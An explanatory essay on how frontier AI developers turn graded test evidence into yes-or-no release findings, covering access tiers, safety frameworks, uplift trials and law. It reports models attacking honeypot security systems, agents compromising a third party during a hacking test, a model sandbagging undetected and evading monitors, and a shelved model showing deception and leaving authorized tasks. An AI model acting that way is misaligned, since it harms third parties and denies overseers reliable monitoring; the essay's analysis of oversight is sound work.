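# Yes-or-no release decisions and graded evidence for frontier AI models

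## What a release decides and what evidence stands behind it

After a company trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model, it must decide whether people outside the company may use it, and on what terms. The decision matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because the abilities that help a security engineer or a biologist can also help an attacker. Two current frontier models are GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

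Developers test frontier AI models before releasing them. The tests yield graded evidence, meaning results that support a claim to some degree, such as a success rate or an estimate with a margin of error. The developer usually draws a release finding from that evidence, which is a conclusion that the model may or may not be released under a stated set of safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

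### Using a model and holding a copy of it

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer combines with a user's request to produce an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its servers and let people send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. Or it can release the model with open weights, which means publishing the file for download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, copy it and train it further, and the developer cannot take it back.

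*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference by treating a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Access through a service is like a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled interaction "structured access", and it requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model, when and for what. Some are built into the software, and others are procedures, such as vetting users and turning away anyone who wants the model for medical diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its restrictions.

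Holding back part of the information does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that tended to produce offensive text. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them its full capabilities.

One objection to structured access is that it lets a company with commercial interests decide who gets what access. Shevlane concedes this but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. In this view, open release lets each user use the technology freely but gives them no say in how others use it.

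### Six levels of access

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the release options in six levels.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
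| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

As a release becomes more open, outsiders can audit the system better, but the developer has less control over it. Solaiman treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a further decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating is much weaker for downloads, because one recipient can pass the file to another. Weights can also leak when a release starts with hosted access, as they did in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion.

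Solaiman acknowledges that the gradient is a simplification. A staged release is a schedule rather than an amount of access, so it fits awkwardly on a line between closed and open. We also cannot tell from a model's level how many people will use it. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) separates availability from accessibility. For example, anyone may download Llama 3 405B, but many cannot afford to run it, while a person with no technical background can use ChatGPT through a text box. The paper divides accessibility into resourcing, usability and utility, which cover such things as computing costs, interfaces and the languages a model handles. These directly affect exposure, which is how much use a release allows, whether counted in users, requests or abilities.

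### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full model and published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use GPT-2 for fake news, impersonation and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI began releasing larger versions on a schedule, which it called staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the four versions: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

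OpenAI hoped to learn from each stage before starting the next, and to give others time to study the models and adapt. Four research organizations worked with the company on the risks and had early access to the larger versions under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

The evidence was mixed. When OpenAI released the largest version, it reported a Cornell University survey in which people gave that model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI treated the small increase over the 774-million version as a reason to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had written in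 August that a working detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues explain that the team watched public forums, and that states and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe.

It is hard to tell how much these results affected the release decision. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's finding or malicious use could change its plan, but it did not specify what result would do so. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, and other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI said it completed the sequence to give the field a test case of a full staged release.

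Shevlane does not count the release of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at the risky things, and OpenAI had no control over what people did with them after downloading them.

### What a release can grade

A developer that keeps the weights has finer control over a release. It can limit who uses the model and for what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that in April 2026 the company offered the model only to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work. A developer can also limit the abilities available to users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a fallback for the general version that sends requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A developer can cap the number of requests each user may send, as OpenAI did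 with its image generator DALL·E 2, or release abilities in stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) set out a plan to give GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to a wider group of defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

A developer can combine these choices to give one model several access tiers, each made up of users who get the same abilities under the same conditions. Open weights allow far less of this, because once the file is public the developer can't control who uses the model, which abilities they get or how much they use it.

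All four concern people outside the company, but a frontier model is in use inside the company before anyone outside has it. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Because the model seemed likely to be very capable and the company worried that it could damage internal systems, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

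OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after AI agents that were taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. The incident involved neither a malicious user nor a release. Deciding not to release a model therefore leaves some risk in place, and the company needs some of the evidence before its own staff start working with the model.

### The kinds of evidence

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a standard method of scoring. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score cannot show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also suspected that test material had entered the training data, a problem known as contamination, so it built a second set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. A benchmark score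 is a matter of degree because it is a proportion on a sample of tasks, and each flaw in a set of 20 accounts for 5% of the score.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous behavior or work with it toward a dangerous result. In OpenAI's expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. One such success proves that the model can do this with expert users, but we can still only estimate how often it would succeed for other people. A failure would have shown only that these experts did not succeed in the time they had.

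Human uplift trials measure how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools. Typically, one group works with the model and another without it, on a safe stand-in for the real task. Anthropic included two such trials in its assessment of Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. The measured difference between groups has a margin of error because the people within each group vary a good deal. It is also uncertain how well results on the stand-in apply to the real task.

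Testers check safeguards by attacking them, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers, separate automatic systems that label requests or answers as risky, may catch some of the requests the model doesn't refuse. But these percentages cover only the attacks in the set, and real attackers will look for others.

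Alignment tests look for harmful actions that nobody requested. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems within reach, as a honeypot, to see whether a model would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Zero attempts in a limited number of tests gives an upper bound on the true rate, but that bound is above zero. The result also applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test. That assumption is getting weaker, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

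### The finding and the access

Developers turn this mixture into a finding under a safety framework, a set of published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced two yes-or-no conclusions about GPT-6 Astra. The model met the company's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards, and its safeguards were sufficient for release. The findings for the next generation were also yes-or-no. GPT-6.2 Astra met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

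Developers decide separately who can use the model and for what. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from Mythos Preview remained low, but withheld the model from the public because of the model's hacking skills. It stated that its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was not the reason.

Safeguards can also reflect doubt that a yes-or-no finding leaves out. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

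The usual picture of release as a yes-or-no decision fits the finding fairly well but access much less well, at least where the developer keeps the weights. Since November 2026, Anthropic has offered Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards.

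## How graded test results become a yes-or-no finding

Most leading developers have published a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve. The first element they share is a set of capability thresholds, the levels at which a dangerous ability calls for stronger safeguards. Typically, staff test the model, estimate what it could do in the wrong hands and compare that estimate with the threshold. If the model exceeds the threshold, they judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and then senior people sign off. Each step loses some of the detail in the evidence.

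### From a test score to a sign-off

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out this process for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could create a kind of threat with no precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

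OpenAI begins with automated evaluations. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, it tests a version that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people may later find better ways to use the model. For each evaluation, OpenAI chooses an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

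A Capabilities Report presents the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for "deep dives" such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. In making its decision, the group considers other evidence besides the scores, including how sound the tests were.

If the model is over the threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, and gives evidence of how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it is unsure, it can ask for more tests. If it decides they do not, it can suggest better safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

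Limits on access can count at this stage, because OpenAI treats restricting a model to trustworthy users as a possible safeguard. The group must be "confident" that the safeguards suffice before it recommends a release, but OpenAI does not specify how confident. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance and that the framework therefore commits OpenAI to little.

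### What the three frameworks require

More recently, Anthropic updated its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to version 3.4, effective July 8, and Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1, dated April 17.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Uplift for actors with low to medium resources, leading to additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
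| Standard for safeguards | They "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | They bring the remaining risk to "an acceptable level" |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |

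None of the three companies gives a number for how much help with a weapon is too much, or for how much remaining risk is acceptable. The yes-or-no finding depends on how the reviewers interpret words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently".

The thresholds for automated AI research include numbers. Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Anthropic still revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

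Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) relied more on fixed rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, says the company first committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. It also left a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. It began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

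Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The "strong argument" standard is one of the recommendations. Anthropic expects to meet it for the weapons threshold in the table but doesn't guarantee that it will. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that assesses the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't automatically require the company to pause. It has promised delays only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

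Google DeepMind has added some gradation to its thresholds. Below its Critical Capability Levels, which concern severe harm, it now has Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. It also sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. The definition of one tracked level explicitly includes uncertainty. A model reaches that level when it is stealthy enough and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

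Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. The Frontier Risk newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. It describes this practice in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union.

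OpenAI says that some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. This is in some tension with the company's view that a test gives only a lower bound on ability. A lower bound can rule out a capability only if the testers also assume that nobody will get much better performance from the model than they did.

Suppose the threshold is a twofold uplift, meaning that novices succeed twice as often with the model as without it. A trial of model A gives an estimated uplift of 1.3 (95% interval 0.8 to 2.1), and a trial of model B gives 3.0 (1.9 to 4.7). The developer will tolerate a 2.5% chance that a model it clears is really over the threshold, so in practice it clears a model only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 2.

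We can turn the intervals into chances by assuming that the logarithm of the true uplift follows a normal distribution centered on the logarithm of the estimate. This log-normal reading suits ratios because it treats a doubling and a halving as equally large. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations. For model A, the natural logarithms of 2.1 and 0.8 differ by 0.965, so one standard deviation is 0.246. The logarithm of the threshold, 2, is 0.431 above that of the estimate, 1.3. That is 1.75 standard deviations, so there is a 4% chance that the true uplift is over the threshold. For model B, the threshold is 1.75 standard deviations below the estimate, so the chance is 96%.

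| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated uplift (95% interval) | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.1) | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.7) |
| Chance that the true uplift is above 2 | About 4% | About 96% |
| Over the threshold, unless the chance is 2.5% or less? | Yes | Yes |
| Over the threshold, if that is more likely than not? | No | Yes |
| Over the threshold, only if the chance is at least 97.5%? | No | No |

The "cannot rule out" rule puts both models over the threshold, although one is probably well below it. A rule that requires strong proof of danger clears them both. Only the middle rule gives them different results, but it would clear a model with a 49% chance of being over the threshold.

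A strict rule makes sense if wrongly clearing a model is much worse than wrongly restricting one. Let p be the chance that the model is over the threshold, L the loss from clearing a model that is over it, and C the loss from restricting a model that is not. Restricting the model is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L). Tolerating a 2.5% chance that the model is over the threshold is therefore right if L is 39 times C. For a mistake that might help someone start a pandemic, a ratio of 39 may be too low. OpenAI has given neither a tolerance nor a loss ratio for its rule, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is.

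The outcome also depends on the size of the trial. With a little over a quarter more participants and the same estimate, the upper end of model A's interval would fall below 2, and the developer would clear the model. The rule so gives developers a reason to run larger trials. But a larger trial does not remove the doubt about the safe stand-in, and attackers might use the model more skillfully than the participants did.

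### A trial with 153 novices

Real trials can leave even more doubt than this example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with physical laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 participants attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and 76 to use only the internet.

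The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of the tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells (68.8% with AI, 55.3% without), which narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059).

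Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also looked at how far people got within each task, and estimated that the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

Under a twofold threshold, a developer that tolerates a 2.5% chance of exceeding it could not clear the models on these results. On the log-normal reading, the pooled estimate leaves about a 13% chance that the true uplift is above 2. The finding is the same on the main measure, which may seem odd because the group with AI did slightly worse on it. Four of 77 succeeded with AI and five of 76 without it, a ratio of 0.8, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.8. Under a threefold threshold, the developer could have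 cleared the models on either figure.

"No significant difference" is therefore a much weaker result than "no dangerous uplift". If AI made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need about 230 people in each group, three times as many as this one had, for a typical confidence interval to rule out more than a doubling of the success rate.

The trial also does not fully match the thresholds companies use. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, while the comparison group in the trial had the internet of 2025. The AI models in the trial are more than a year old, and current models are much more capable.

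### OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its rule to GPT-6 Astra. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at "High".

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

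OpenAI acted on its doubt immediately. It isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, strengthened protection for the model's weights, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. By then the company was saying that Astra "may meet" the threshold, and its largest planned training run was on hold. The run resumed on August 28.

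In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model with Critical cybersecurity capabilities until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on August 18. Some work on Astra had continued under the stricter controls.

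On September 1 OpenAI changed its finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets". By then, besides scoring well on benchmarks, Astra had found and used two flaws that nobody had reported while working on the set of recent browser flaws. In tests led by experts, it had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

Even successes like these don't settle the finding on their own, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the examples OpenAI described come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how far they generalize. The change in wording had limited practical effect, because OpenAI had been applying its strictest security controls to Astra since August, when it only suspected that the model was over the threshold.

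The second finding on September 1 was that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considered two routes to harm, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. For malicious users, it cited Astra's higher refusal rate under jailbreak attempts, along with classifiers and stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, and it limited access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. For unauthorized actions, it relied on monitoring and alignment tests. In one new test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action the model was attempting, and Astra never looked for a way around the block. After 100 tests without a violation, a model's true violation rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and after 1,000 tests about 0.3%.

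OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a safety overview that contains evidence for and against the model's safety. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on evaluations, it could do so undetected. It could also sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks.

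These results make the others harder to interpret. Fewer flags could mean that the model behaves better, or partly that its bad behavior is harder to detect. OpenAI points out that it found the evasion largely in tests where it told the model to evade, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. That may well justify a release, but the finding that the safeguards suffice would have been worded the same if the monitoring results had been better.

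### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

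The obstacle was how the model tended to behave, not a dangerous ability as such. In the 2025 framework, several claims can support a finding that safeguards suffice, including that the model is well aligned, that people and AI systems oversee it effectively, and that it lacks the permissions to do serious damage. In principle, a developer can therefore make up for weaker alignment with closer monitoring or fewer permissions. But OpenAI had reported weeks earlier that models of the Astra class could evade some of its monitors, which made monitoring a less attractive substitute.

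A "no" of this kind applies to one model, and a later model in the same product line may soon get a different finding. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

### Stating confidence in a safety case

Some researchers want developers to set out their reasoning in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organized argument, strong enough to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Google DeepMind already requires one before externally deploying a model that has reached a critical level.

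The conclusion of a safety case is usually still yes or no, since a system either is or is not "acceptably safe". But a safety case breaks that conclusion down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, and people can say how confident they are in each. The conclusion can be much less certain than any single claim. Suppose a case rests on five claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

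Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put such numbers on a real type of argument, that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. They used language models in place of a panel of experts to estimate the probability of each claim in the argument. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but thought that trying to do so could improve the safety case itself.

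Safety methods from other industries also may not carry over to AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers normally assess a system under specified conditions and focus on its intended use rather than on attacks. A general-purpose model isn't confined to a narrow set of conditions, and deliberate misuse is one of the main worries. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI quickly runs into unsolved scientific problems.

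OpenAI also regards full safety cases as a distant goal. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it calls them "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover the decision to start or continue training, which comes well before a release. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed review. A colleague looks for holes in the safety case and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The dissenting report preserves some of the disagreement that a single finding hides, although the final decision is still yes or no.

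None of the three companies sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm in its framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It gives figures for severity, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September contain no estimate of the probability. Google DeepMind asks whether safeguards have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". Anthropic must assess the remaining risk of each threat in its Risk Reports but need not express it as a number.

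## Why the decision stays yes or no

Developers vary the access they give to a model, but their findings about its risk are still yes or no. They could instead publish an estimate of the risk and let access grow as the evidence improved. Six causes help explain why the findings stay yes or no. Commercial pressure and the need for someone to take responsibility are good reasons for a definite decision, but not for limiting it to two options. The permanence of open weights is a good reason for a real yes-or-no decision, since a developer can't recall them after release. Legal definitions, costs and a lack of finer tools mostly explain the practice without justifying it.

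### Rules, standards and commercial pressure

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and its rivals may be about to release theirs. If access follows a sliding scale, managers can always argue for a little more, and no single concession looks serious. A fixed line is harder to argue away because people can see when the company crosses it.

Legal scholars have studied a similar choice in lawmaking, between rules, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a safe speed. Drivers know what the speed limit requires before they set out, but a court decides afterwards what the duty required. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually take more work to write, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to do what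 the law intends when they can easily work out how it applies to them.

This supports setting the terms of a release in advance, but it doesn't show that there should be only two outcomes, because Kaplow treats the level of detail in a law as a separate question. An income tax with seven rates is as much a rule as a tax with one. Before testing a model, a developer could commit to releasing it to everyone if the upper end of its uplift estimate is below 2, to vetted organizations if it is between 2 and 3, and to nobody outside the company if it is higher. Outsiders could check these three tiers about as easily as a single cutoff.

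A single threshold also concentrates the pressure on results close to it. In the earlier example, model A's uplift estimate had an upper end of 2.1 against a threshold of 2. If a new analysis lowers the upper end to 1.99, the developer goes from restricting the model to releasing it, so anyone who wants the release has a strong motive to look for such an analysis. If access instead fell steadily from full at 1.5 to none at 2.5, the same change would raise it only from 40% to 51% of the maximum.

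Most current frameworks combine a yes-or-no decision with vague tests. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI both has to meet it and decides what it means. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The scores measure what the companies had written, which may differ from what they did, and several have since revised their frameworks.

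Companies change fixed thresholds too. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024, and OpenAI was still rewriting its rules for "Critical" models when it first suspected that it had one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. But readers could see that Anthropic had removed the buffer, whereas a company can interpret "sufficiently" more loosely without changing the text. Commercial pressure is therefore a good reason to set precise thresholds, though the current frameworks provide little of this visibility.

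### The go/no-go review

Someone has to take responsibility for a release, and that is harder when access widens gradually. If a company goes from 20 customers to 2,000 and then to 20 million in small steps, there may be no point at which anyone accepts the risk of the full release.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes a review that avoids this. Staff first run a "maximal capability evaluation" to find the outer limits of what the model can do. If the model exceeds a threshold, they report to the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders must approve the safeguard plan. Staff then retest the model with the safeguards in place, and the leaders review the results "as part of a go/no-go decision". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three stages, "anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; and decide",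 and also involves senior decision-makers.

An executive who signs off on a release has to make a definite decision, but can attach conditions to it. For example, the executive can approve a model for 20 named customers for one month, then approve or refuse the next step based on what the company has learned. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can already suggest different release conditions. Releasing in steps would require more reviews, but each would leave a record of who accepted what.

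It would also help to record how confident the signatories were. Otherwise, if the model later causes harm, nobody can tell from the finding whether the executive knowingly took a risk or relied on evidence that turned out to be wrong.

In practice, many companies make yes-or-no release decisions without much of the accountability that would justify them. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who had the final say or could veto a release. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Amazon gives the decision to a group, "senior leadership", rather than one person.

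### What the law counts as deployment

California, New York and the European Union all attach important legal duties to a single moment of release, which may give companies a reason to treat release as a single decision. But none of them requires a company to give everyone access at once.

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) treats a frontier model as deployed once an outside party can use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving someone the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

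New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brings the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same definition of "deploy" and requires a transparency report at the same point.

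In the EU, the key event is "placing on the market", which Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes as the first time a provider makes a model available there. Companies can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, whose safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

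| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the main report is due | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The same | Before the model is placed on the market |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Examples of other duties | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Risk decisions about development and use; reports of serious incidents |
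| Room for gradation | Thresholds may have several tiers | Thresholds may have several tiers | Staged access can be a safeguard |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a yes-or-no finding. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are "acceptable" before going ahead. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must add safeguards until they are. But staged access is one of the safeguards they can use. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the code's example, in which a developer starts with registered users of its API and widens access after monitoring shows this has gone well.

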